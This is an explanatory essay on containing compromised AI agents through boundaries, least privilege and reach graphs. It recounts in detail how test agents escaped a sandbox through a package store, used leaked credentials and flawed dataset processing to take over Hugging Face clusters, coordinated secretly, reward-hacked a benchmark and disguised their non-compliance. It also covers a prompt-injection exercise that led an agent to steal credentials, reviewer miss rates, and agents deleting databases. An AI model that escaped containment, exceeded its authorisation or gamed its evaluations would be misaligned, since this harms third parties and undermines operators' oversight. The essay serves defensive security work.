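# Designing infrastructure so that a misaligned agent's compromise stays locally bounded

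## What it means for a compromise to stay local

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can run code, call other services and work through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Companies use agents to write software, run servers and handle correspondence, and AI laboratories also use them to run experiments on other models. This work requires access to real systems, and an agent will occasionally use that access in a way its operator did not want. The design of the surrounding infrastructure largely determines how much damage this does, such as whether it affects one folder of files or the company's whole database.

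An operator typically gives an agent a place to run code, files to read and write, network connections, and credentials (the keys, tokens and passwords that other systems accept as proof of permission). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterpart agencies abroad, says these privileges directly determine how much risk an agent can introduce. Together they set the agent's reach, which is everything it could read, change or destroy if compromised, either directly or by using what it finds. Security writers call this the "blast radius". For example, if someone has left a database password in a folder that the agent may read, the database is within reach too.

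A compromise stays local when a boundary limits the agent's reach to roughly what its task requires. A boundary is a technical limit outside the model that holds whatever the model decides. For example, the lack of any network route to the payroll system is a boundary, but an instruction to leave that system alone is not. A local compromise can still be harmful, since an agent confined to one workspace can wreck that workspace.

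### Misalignment, hijacking and error

An agent counts as compromised once its actions no longer serve its operator, and this can come about in three ways.

Misalignment means that the model itself pursues something its operator did not intend. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they require a reboot. In a hijacking, an outsider takes control of the agent, usually by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, an email or a file that the agent then follows as if they came from its operator. An error involves no unintended goal or attacker. The AI company Anthropic keeps a log of misbehaviour by its own agents, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some entries. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction,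 another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to restructure a production database.

The three are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic attributes those incidents to overeagerness, where the model understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve, and says it does not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. In July 2026, test agents at OpenAI got out of their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls those actions misaligned with the assigned tasks, although the agents were mostly looking for answers to a test. An engineer writing firewall rules doesn't have to decide whether this was misalignment or extreme overeagerness.

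The main attraction of a boundary is that it limits what an agent does, whatever the reason. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, uses credentials as an example. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which an agent's code runs apart from the host machine. A secret that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause would have been a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

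The same account describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which one of Anthropic's researchers, playing the attacker, tricked an employee into giving a prepared prompt to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to collect the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences inside the model work by detecting departures from the user's request, but here the theft was part of the request, though the employee didn't know it. Blocking outbound traffic or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's view would have stopped the theft, but little else would have.

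A boundary does not prevent harm that is possible within it. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar points out that a sandboxed agent with legitimate access to both a secret and the internet can still leak the secret.

### Why a scheming model is harder to hold

A model is scheming when it deliberately pursues goals its operator does not share and hides that it is doing so. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines scheming in much the same way, as covertness combined with misalignment. A scheming model already has valid credentials and a job that explains its presence, whereas a hijacker has to get instructions into the agent from outside and often knows little about what the agent can reach.

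A misaligned agent may also wait until deployment to act on its goal. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that training has left with a subtly wrong goal, which passes its safety tests and diverges only in deployment. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This is true by definition, since the agent is described as passing its tests, but it is probably too strong as a forecast because a real scheming agent might slip up in a test. Still, the concern has some support, as the Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations.

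Knowledge of the systems matters too. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, borrows from the study of human insiders the idea that access includes a "special understanding" of the organisation. An agent that maintains a company's infrastructure code sees in its ordinary work how the network rules and permissions fit together and where they don't.

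Pistillo and colleagues go on to call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the one human staff pose. That is hard to accept once one counts heads. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that drew on interviews and a workshop run by the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND, notes that agents can coordinate with copies of themselves and run thousands of intelligent probes in parallel without tiring. No employee can do that. Models trained on similar data are also likely to share blind spots, so a second agent reviewing the first one's work is a weaker check than a second person would be. (Agents have a handicap as well: they cannot plug in a USB stick or follow somebody through a locked door without human help.)

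It is uncertain how much of this describes present systems. Pistillo and colleagues stress that misbehaviour in adversarial tests need not carry over to deployment. But in early 2026 the evaluation group METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own while no person knows about it, and may have had a motive to do so. This threat is harder to design for than hijacking, because a boundary has to withstand a long, informed search from the inside, possibly by many workloads (running jobs such as evaluations, training runs or agent sessions) at once.

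### Likelihood and damage

The expected loss from a failure is its probability *p* multiplied by the damage *D* it would cause. Anthropic reports that safeguards and training have steadily lowered *p*, while *D* keeps growing as models become more capable and receive more access. By May 2026 the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier.

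Some made-up numbers show why the second factor deserves separate attention. If better training cuts *p* tenfold while new permissions raise *D* a hundredfold, the expected loss has gone up tenfold, even though the model behaves better than before. Volume matters too. Suppose each run has one chance in 10,000 of going badly wrong. Over 10,000 independent runs the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. An operator at that scale should plan on a failure somewhere, and what remains open is how large it can get. (Copies of one model are not really independent. A shared flaw could produce long quiet stretches and then many failures together, which means that a limit for each workload is not quite enough; the total has to be bearable as well.)

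Scheming adds another reason to work on *D*. Nobody has a trustworthy estimate of *p*, and a model that hides its aims would distort the evidence behind any estimate, but a cap on damage doesn't depend on knowing *p*. It also isn't safe to assume that *p* will keep falling. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions nobody thought to write down.

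### Supervising an agent and bounding it

An operator can supervise what an agent does, or bound what it is able to do. Claude Code started with supervision, asking the user for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic found that the more prompts users saw, the less attention they paid to each one.

By itself, a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the prompts concerned harmless actions. A later experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), provides stronger evidence. A research vendor put 1,053 paid testers through coding sessions and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5%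 after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them more relaxed than real developers, but the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue.

Anthropic's remedy was an automatic reviewer, a second model that judges risky actions before they run. It missed about 17% of 52 real overeager actions from Anthropic staff's sessions, though with so small a sample the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. It did better on the commands in the testers' experiment, blocking 89%.

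So the automated reviewer does far better than a tired human, but combining the two helps less than one might hope. The reviewer let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of those. The other 110, about one in ten of all the dangerous commands, got past both.

The chance of a miss grows with repeated attempts. If the reviewer misses each dangerous action 17% of the time and the attempts are independent, an agent that tries three has a 43% chance of getting at least one past it. (Claude Code stops relying on the reviewer after three refusals in a row, for about this reason.) The miss rate also seems to depend heavily on the setting. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test on server chores, with instructions of varying vagueness, in which the safeguard let through 115 of the 142 actions it should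 have stopped, or 81%. Some of those never reached the reviewing model, because the product exempts certain kinds of action from review, but the miss rate among those that did was still 70%. An AI model did the labelling with some human checking, and the scenarios were designed to be difficult, so the figure shouldn't be read as a rate for everyday use.

Boundaries also fail, and Anthropic says that many of its most surprising security failures happened at boundaries. But a boundary lets harm through because somebody left a gap, which an engineer who finds it can close, whereas a reviewer with a known miss rate lets some harm through even when it works as designed.

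The serious objection to relying on boundaries is that useful agents may need too much access for boundaries to contain them. Shlegeris (2025), in *Comparing risk from internally deployed AI*, distinguishes how a company protects itself from outsiders and from insiders. The company uses fixed, automatic limits against outsiders. For example, a cloud provider's customer should not be able to open another customer's storage, whatever they run on their rented machine. Engineers inside the company need broad and detailed access, so the company relies on people checking each other's work. Shlegeris guesses that AI agents doing engineering will need an insider's access, which fixed limits cannot fully protect, and will outnumber their overseers, as outsiders do.

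Shlegeris is unsure about this guess, but Anthropic's remark about routine access to critical services fits it. So does the gap between practice and official advice, since the Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A reader's reply to Shlegeris sketches a compromise in which one agent writes code, another reviews it and another guards sensitive data, each with its own permissions. The same reader doubts that companies would stick to this, because a single agent that does everything is cheaper and easier to build. That seems right about the incentives, but there are many options between giving an agent all of its operator's permissions and giving it none. Boundaries are useful in that range, with supervision covering the access that has to stay open.

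### Least privilege and assumed breach

This approach combines two ideas that are older than AI agents, least privilege and assuming breach. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. A calendar assistant that needs only its own user's meetings, for example, should not be able to read every meeting in the company. For agents, *AI Security Priorities* recommends short-lived identities with permissions for one task, instead of the common practice of letting an agent inherit all its user's permissions. Assuming breach means designing a system as though an intruder were already inside. McKerchar recalls that security teams adopted this idea about a decade ago, when they stopped trying to prevent every piece of malware from running and worked on limiting the damage. McKerchar proposes that designers of agents likewise expect the model to be compromised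 and keep the controls outside it. Designers who assume this have reason to apply least privilege even to an agent that has never misbehaved.

### The cloud in plain words

Most agents with serious access run in a cloud, meaning on rented or shared machines in data centres. A few terms describe where the boundaries there can lie.

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, with its own operating system. One physical machine can host many, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. A container is a lighter alternative that packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a separate view of the machine. Ordinary containers on one machine share that machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape from one container into others, whereas code in a virtual machine would normally have to get past the hypervisor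 as well.

A cluster is a group of machines that operators manage as one, usually with software called Kubernetes, which decides which machine runs which container. This is efficient, but it means two unrelated workloads may run on the same hardware.

A role is a named set of permissions, such as reading one file store or starting new machines, that a person, program or machine can take on. A token is a piece of data that proves the right to use such permissions, often for a limited time. Many systems check only whether the token is valid, not who presents it, so a thief can use a stolen token about as well as its owner can.

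The control plane is the set of systems that create machines, set network rules and grant permissions. When a team starts an agent session, the control plane finds a machine in the cluster, starts the container or virtual machine, attaches a role to it and decides which networks it can reach. Every boundary around the agent is a control plane setting or depends on one. An agent that gets into the control plane can loosen the limits on itself and on every other workload, so its own credentials should not give it access there.

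## How OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 8 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Nobody had asked them to break in. They faced several boundaries, first at OpenAI and then at Hugging Face, and got past most of them in less than a week.

Both companies have published technical accounts. OpenAI also let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

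### The test and its surroundings

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a secret string, called a flag, from the system it attacked. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, to measure the most the models could do. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model that it did not intend to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model.

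OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own container, and intended to keep them from contacting one another. It controlled the network separately from the containers, so an agent could not get internet access just by breaking out of its container. But the agents needed to install software packages, and for that they could contact an internal package store, a copy of the commercial product Artifactory that OpenAI ran itself. The store fetched packages from public sources for them, so every agent could reach the same internet-connected system.

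### Getting out of OpenAI's environment

The ban on internet access failed first. The network rules stopped agents from opening internet connections themselves, but the package store could open connections for them. The agents found a previously unknown flaw that let them misuse the store this way, and on 8 July they used it to load outside web pages, beginning with an open-source project's public bug tracker.

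OpenAI had some warning, because agents had reached the internet through the same store in May and taken control of the store in late June. OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July, blocked the flaws it then knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again within about a day.

On 9 July two agents separately took full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, which should have confined whatever their code did. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. Keeping network rules separate from the container helps in exactly this situation, and the rules worked even though the agent controlled the machine. The agent then went through the package store. The rules had to allow traffic to the store, so their protection depended on the store's own security.

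The agents also found a more convenient base outside OpenAI that day. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put an application on the internet that ran code for anyone, with no login to act as a boundary. The agents took over the customer's container and used it to run scripts and contact other sites more freely than the package store allowed. Meanwhile, they used a leaked credential to store files in a stranger's account on another service, which OpenAI does not name.

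### Getting into Hugging Face

The agents had guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their tests. Some of what they wanted was in datasets that were private or required the owner's approval. Hugging Face's ordinary access controls worked reasonably well at first. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had seen no agent register an account. Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, and only a few got approval for the restricted datasets they requested.

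Then, on 10 July, an agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face, all with permission to upload. With these, it didn't need to find a flaw in the login system to get into the accounts. It passed the credentials on to the other agents.

An ordinary Hugging Face account gives no access to the company's internal systems, but its holder can upload datasets, which the company's data-processing workers (the production machines that prepare datasets for display) will open. The processing software therefore has to protect the company's computers from strangers' files, and it can do so only if it treats every upload purely as data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew whose agents were responsible, describes this pipeline as where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed".

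Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker return some of its own files, including production credentials. About eleven and a half hours later, another agent used a different flaw to run commands on a worker. Agents went on to run code on 41 workers.

### From one worker to several clusters

A company that routinely processes files from strangers should expect a worker to be compromised occasionally. This intrusion became serious because of the access the workers had.

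The agent used a worker's Kubernetes permissions to get into a more privileged workload and from there took control of the underlying machine, which the worker's container should have prevented. Hugging Face ran several clusters, which might have confined the compromise to one of them, but the worker's token let the agent read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to the clusters. Around midnight the agent used that secret to list about 54 destinations and to inspect a cluster as widely as an administrator could, though it could not change anything there.

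Early on 12 July, agents started their own workloads in two other connected clusters, and at least one of these workloads had control of the host machine. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in a single worker to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face also protected its source code by accepting connections to its code repositories only from its VPN, a private network for its own computers. But the secrets stored in a cluster included a key for joining the VPN. The agents used it to connect the container they had taken over at Modal, then downloaded four private code repositories. They had also obtained a signing key, the secret that a system uses to issue tokens, and used it to make a token to fetch a private 731 MB benchmark file from a user's account.

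After compromising the first worker, the agents made much of their progress by presenting valid credentials to systems that worked as designed. Even if Hugging Face had fixed the original flaw in its dataset software, an attacker who compromised any worker could still have reached the clusters, the VPN and the source code.

### The size of the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the company's technical timeline, reconstructs about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. About 44% of the recovered actions took place on 11 July, the day the agents first got into a worker.

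Not all of the 17,600 actions gave Hugging Face a chance to stop the attack. The security vendor Anzenna points out that the 4,914 actions of the first two days ran in OpenAI's sandbox and on the base at Modal, before the agents had touched Hugging Face, which leaves about 12,700. The line between the two phases is probably not that clean, since Wijk and colleagues describe agents trying to register accounts and requesting datasets on 10 July. Many of the actions were also variations on one another, and Hugging Face sorted the whole set into about 6,280 groups.

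In its first disclosure, Hugging Face could not yet say whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. According to the later timeline, the agents accessed five customer datasets. They also collected credentials for several cloud environments, the code repositories and the company's internal messaging platform, so they could have taken much more data than they did.

The attack had looked to Hugging Face like the work of one autonomous system using many short-lived sandboxes. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 700 separately launched agents had taken part, out of about 1,200 that had discovered a way to leave messages for each other. Of the agents that had already been using these messages for some hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it.

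Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but most had already stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that seem to have done most of the coordinating. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect an outside process killed the runs. The attack might well have gone further otherwise, so the final tally is a poor guide to how far the agents could have gone.

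### What the agents were after

OpenAI explains the attack as cheating on a test. The agents looked for solutions online instead of producing the attacks the test was supposed to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking, when a model earns credit for a task without doing it as intended.

Many of the agents had little chance of solving their tasks honestly. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model had solved 198 of them across many attempts in OpenAI's own testing. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken with the specified flaw, although nobody intended to set impossible tasks. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

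Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat but differ somewhat on what they wanted from Hugging Face. Within hours of contacting each other, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. They avoided relying on the calculated flags because they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. So they went to Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and only secondarily for answers.

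The researchers had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to understand or get at the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' past attempts. Most expressed some interest in both. The researchers did not have time to check the labels in detail and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, so the result is best read as a correction of emphasis. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, notes that an edit elsewhere similarly replaced firm language about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections.

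The agents broke into Hugging Face to get around a safeguard they had read about in the benchmark's paper, a scorer that checks how an agent obtained its flag. OpenAI had not set up any such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated.

The agents showed little sign of wanting to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was fairly cautiously mapping out what it could do. But the agents often recognised that they had no permission. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and a third avoided rebooting Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials.

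The agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw, but the instruction could not stop them from doing otherwise, and they spent much of their effort making it look as though they had complied.

### What held

Some of the boundaries worked. OpenAI blocked direct internet connections, as described above, and least privilege limited what one GPT-5.6 Sol agent could do inside Hugging Face. The agent got temporary credentials that belonged to a production machine, which let it read details of that machine and its workload. When it tried to list other parts of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets, the system denied access.

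The refusal blocked that agent's route but did not stop the intrusion, because another agent used the worker's own token, which had wider permissions, to reach the access tool's secret. Hugging Face had limited one credential on its workers tightly and another loosely, and with hundreds of agents searching, the outcome depended on the looser one.

The separation between customers at Modal also seems to have held. Akshat Bubna, Modal's technology chief, told Reuters that a customer had published an endpoint that let anyone run code in the customer's sandboxes, and that neither Modal's platform nor its isolation had been compromised (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). This is Modal's own assessment, but OpenAI's account agrees that the agents gained full control inside the customer's container without compromising the underlying platform. Isolation between customers doesn't protect a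 customer that opens its own sandboxes to the internet, which a cloud provider can't easily prevent.

Hugging Face also reported that it had verified its published packages and container images as clean, and had found no tampering with public models, datasets and applications. This is the most important item on the list, because an altered package could have spread the compromise to everyone who installed it. It is less clear that a boundary prevented such tampering. On 13 July agents changed a private source repository and opened a draft code change, which set off an automated process that ran code for them. The draft never became part of the main code or a release. But the agents were looking for information about a scorer, so they had little reason to tamper with software that other people download. A compromised agent with a different aim might have gone further with the same access.

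### Whether the incident was new

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an automated "agent collective" acting offensively without authorisation, and describes the abilities it revealed as a critical shift in the security landscape. The security engineer Marius Horatau calls it an ordinary isolation failure. Hugging Face takes a position between the two, saying that AI-driven attacks make a broad and patient campaign cheaper to run and that they operate at machine speed.

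Horatau's description fits most of the reasons the boundaries failed. OpenAI forbade internet access but relied on a shared service that agents had already used to get around the ban. Users had left working credentials in public, a Modal customer had not required a login, and Hugging Face gave machines that open strangers' files a token that could be used to reach its clusters. Anzenna argues that a competent human tester would have recognised every weakness, and that most of them appear in security guidance older than the technology behind today's AI models. OpenAI partly agrees, saying in its report that such attacks "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and recommending least privilege, isolation and strong authentication.

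The description fits less well where agents discovered flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI could not have patched a flaw in the package store that the store's maker did not know about, but it could have followed the principle of assuming breach by expecting the store to fail eventually and limiting what the store could reach. But most companies do not expect an agent being tested to find new flaws in the systems around it, although this incident gives them reason to.

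In OpenAI's favour, the lack of human direction seems new. No person chose Hugging Face as a target or told several hundred agents how to divide the work. Wijk and colleagues also think the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run.

Other parts of OpenAI's account look too strong. It says that the collective successfully completed its objectives, whereas Wijk and colleagues found that in the period they studied the agents never achieved their main goal, a general way to fool the scorer. Much of the joint effort went into projects that failed or rested on mistaken guesses. OpenAI also describes the production environments that the agents attacked as hardened, which is hard to square with a data-processing worker that could read the secret for cluster access. (A company explaining its own lapse has some interest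 in stressing how formidable the intruder was, just as a security vendor has some interest in stressing that good practice would have stopped it.)

It is also uncertain how far the behaviour carries over to agents in everyday use. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, running the models with the software and instructions of its coding product cut their tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the original level. If that result holds up, OpenAI's customers should see this behaviour much less often than its testers did. That setup offers no protection against an attacker who runs a capable model without such instructions, and AI laboratories still have to run tests with the safeguards off.

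Hugging Face's more modest claim has the best support, though a comparison with human attackers would strengthen it. Once it had the right token, a skilled human team might also have got from the first worker to the clusters within 13 hours. The agents were more distinctive in how many unpromising routes they could try. Anzenna notes that they returned repeatedly to earlier leads, switched channels as old ones closed, and rebuilt their tools each time a sandbox started afresh.

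An ordinary weakness is more dangerous when many agents are searching for it. Suppose, for illustration, that a single agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular gap. If 700 agents search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999^700, or about 50%. OpenAI's agents were not independent, which lowers the figure, but they shared their discoveries, so once one agent found a gap, the others could use it too. A security team that ranks repairs by how likely a human intruder is to find each gap would put this one near the bottom of its list.

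## Working out what a compromised agent could reach

An operator can work out an agent's reach in advance by drawing a graph. Each system is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means access to the first gives access to the second. The agent's reach is every node it can get to by following arrows from its starting point. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in AI agents, describes similar graph methods that measure the impact of a malicious action as all the resources someone can access in a graph of permissions.

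An arrow from one system to another can mean that the first stores a credential the second accepts, holds a file the second will run, or can ask the second to act on its behalf. To find everything the agent could reach, the operator starts with the systems the agent can open directly, adds whatever those give access to, and repeats this until nothing new turns up. A careful graph has separate nodes for reading a database and for deleting it, since these are different kinds of access.

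Listing the agent's permissions is only the first step in working out what it could reach. Microsoft's 2015 essay *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* gives the example of a shared server that hundreds of employees log in to. An intruder on that server can collect the employees' credentials over time. Some of those employees administer other people's workstations, and a few of those people administer the company's most valuable system. The list of administrators for that system would look short and sensible, but it wouldn't show that an intruder could reach the system from the shared server.

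Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, defines blast radius as whatever one mistake or compromise can affect before a new authorisation is needed. An operator tracing what an agent can reach can therefore stop where the agent would need new authorisation. If the agent can read a folder containing a key, whatever the key opens counts as reachable, because the agent can use the key without anyone's approval. If a person has to approve each use, the operator can stop at the key, provided that person sometimes refuses. An operator whose reviewers approve nearly everything, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, should probably still count whatever the key opens as reachable.

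Jarmak wants operators to trace every credential, network path, shared file system and service that acts for the agent. For example, an agent that has no permission to delete backups may be able to take on a role that can delete them, or edit the policy that forbids it. The direct evidence for this advice is thin. It consists of two practitioners' accounts of their own experience, which show that such failures happen but not how often.

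### An invented example

The company and numbers in this table are invented. The damage weights follow a scheme in Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, that gives each resource a value from 0 to 1.

| System | How the agent gets there | Damage weight |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Its own permission | 0.3 |
| Package cache | Its own permission | 0.1 |
| Deployment service | Cluster key stored in the package cache | 0.3 |
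| Build server | Same cluster key | 0.2 |
| Log store | Same cluster key | 0.1 |
| Job scheduler | Same cluster key | 0.1 |
| Test environment | Same cluster key | 0.05 |
| Documentation site | Same cluster key | 0.05 |
| Backups | Key stored in the deployment service | 0.8 |
| Customer database | Key stored in the deployment service | 1.0 |
| Payroll | No path | 0.7 |
| Email | No path | 0.5 |

The agent has permission to open two of the twelve systems. One of them, the package cache, stores a cluster key that opens six more, and one of those six, the deployment service, stores keys to the backups and the customer database. The agent can therefore reach 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 of the twelve systems. Removing the cluster key from the cache would reduce that to two without changing the agent's own permissions.

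Counting systems works well enough for that repair, but it can mislead when the choice is less obvious. Suppose the company can't remove the cluster key yet and is considering two partial repairs. It could narrow the key so that it opens only the deployment service, which would cut the number of reachable systems from ten to five. Or it could remove the two stored keys from the deployment service, which would cut the number only to eight. The first repair leaves fewer systems reachable, but they still include the database and the backups, and the total weight of the reachable systems falls only from 3.0 to 2.5. The second repair lowers the total to 1.2.

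Adding up weights is also a simplification. An agent that steals data gains little from reaching the backups as well as the database, because they contain mostly the same records, but an agent that deletes data does far more harm if it can reach both. Jarmak recounts a practitioner's report from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The company could not recover the backups, because the same credentials gave access to the database and the backup store. An operator might therefore give certain pairs of systems their own weight.

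### A measured network

The best evidence that real networks are this connected predates AI agents. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) mapped an organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts, using eight and a half days of records from March 2007. An intruder who controls a machine can usually act as anyone logged in to it. If one of those people administers other machines, the intruder can take those over too and repeat the process. The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 machines that people had logged in to. An intruder starting from any of 981 of them could have compromised more than 1,000 others.

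The graph had about 4.5 million arrows, too many to check by hand. The researchers wrote a program that looks for small sets of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large separate pieces. An administrator accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the program uses the answers to make suggestions in the next round that the administrator is more likely to accept. After ten rounds, which took less than three hours, the administrator had accepted 1,745 of 9,000 suggestions, and the number of dangerous starting points in a sample of 1,000 had fallen from 981 to 41.

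Simpler rules did much worse. Taking administrator rights away from large, powerful groups left about 503 dangerous starting points, and restricting powerful accounts to one machine each left about 776. Applying both rules left about 240. An administrator who follows such rules looks only at the two ends of an arrow, so they can't tell how many longer paths run through it.

These results were calculated from a graph, not measured by attacking the network before and after the changes. The calculation also assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, which favours the intruder. Even if no login ever recurred, though, the median intruder would still reach more than 1,000 machines within four days. The data come from one organisation's Windows network in 2007, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to a modern cloud. The more general finding, that a few thousand reasonable decisions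 about access can add up to almost no separation, probably does apply.

### Parisel's theory of least autonomy

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege is not enough for agents, because they can combine, approve and amplify permissions. An agent may be unable to open a sensitive file but able to approve another agent's request to open it. A review of file permissions would miss that power, and would also miss an agent that writes the evidence the approval depends on.

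A single agent can also cause harm by combining permitted actions. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address, passing every permission check. Muruaga proposes checking each action against what the agent has already done in the session, and tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, by inserting the harmful action directly instead of waiting for a model to be fooled. The success rate for leaking data fell from between 75% and 100% to zero. The agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

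Parisel works at the level of the whole company and at design time, before any agent runs. The theory starts from a "compositional blast radius", which is a distance between two actions and not, as in the usual meaning, a set of things within reach. Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and so on. For actions *a* and *b* on two different resources, the distance is

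d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources (0 for the whole company) and *F* is a multiplier between 1 and 2, set by the more sensitive of the two. Two actions on the same resource have distance zero. Each extra level that the resources share divides the distance by four, apart from the multiplier. In Parisel's example, with *F* at 1.75, a finance resource and an engineering resource are about 0.219 apart, and two resources in different departments of finance are about 0.055 apart.

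The second definition is the agent influence graph, whose nodes are agents. Parisel draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if U can write to something V can read, or the two can message each other, and the potential influence is at least θ, a threshold the company chooses. If the agents interact through a shared resource, the potential influence is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. If they can message each other, the comparison includes all their actions. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

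A company achieves least autonomy when no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance, the company has explicitly permitted every arrow, and no connections between agents would let them bypass an approval or a required separation. In one of Parisel's cases, an agent puts evidence in a review queue, and a second agent reads it and decides whether to release something to the first. Each agent stays within its individual limit, but the first can sway a decision about its own access. Its potential influence on the second is 0.219, which meets the threshold, so the method flags the pair.

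Much of this would fit in an ordinary graph. Microsoft's essay already counted servers that store scripts for other machines to run, which is a case of one party writing what another reads. *ATAG* (2025) applies attack graphs to systems made of several agents, tracing paths from an agent exposed to outsiders, through other vulnerable agents, to the attacker's goal. Whoever builds an attack graph, however, has to specify what the intruder needs for each step, while Parisel's arrows follow from permissions and communication links alone. That makes them easier to draw, though many will be of no use to an attacker. Parisel's treatment of approvals is the more useful addition, because it gives an operator a systematic way to find agents that can influence whoever approves their actions.

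The distance measure is less convincing. A customer database and its backups probably belong to the same division, and in a tree like Parisel's, two resources in one division are at most 0.0625 apart. Suppose two agents work only in that division, one writing maintenance notes and the other reading them, and the second can also delete the backups. With θ at 0.219 there is no arrow between them, although an operator would want to know about this connection. Lowering θ far enough would add the arrow, along with one for nearly every pair of agents that share a file. Parisel answers that ordinary least privilege should govern such local connections, but concedes that the measure doesn't distinguish reading a resource from destroying it. So a company that used the theory would still need damage weights.

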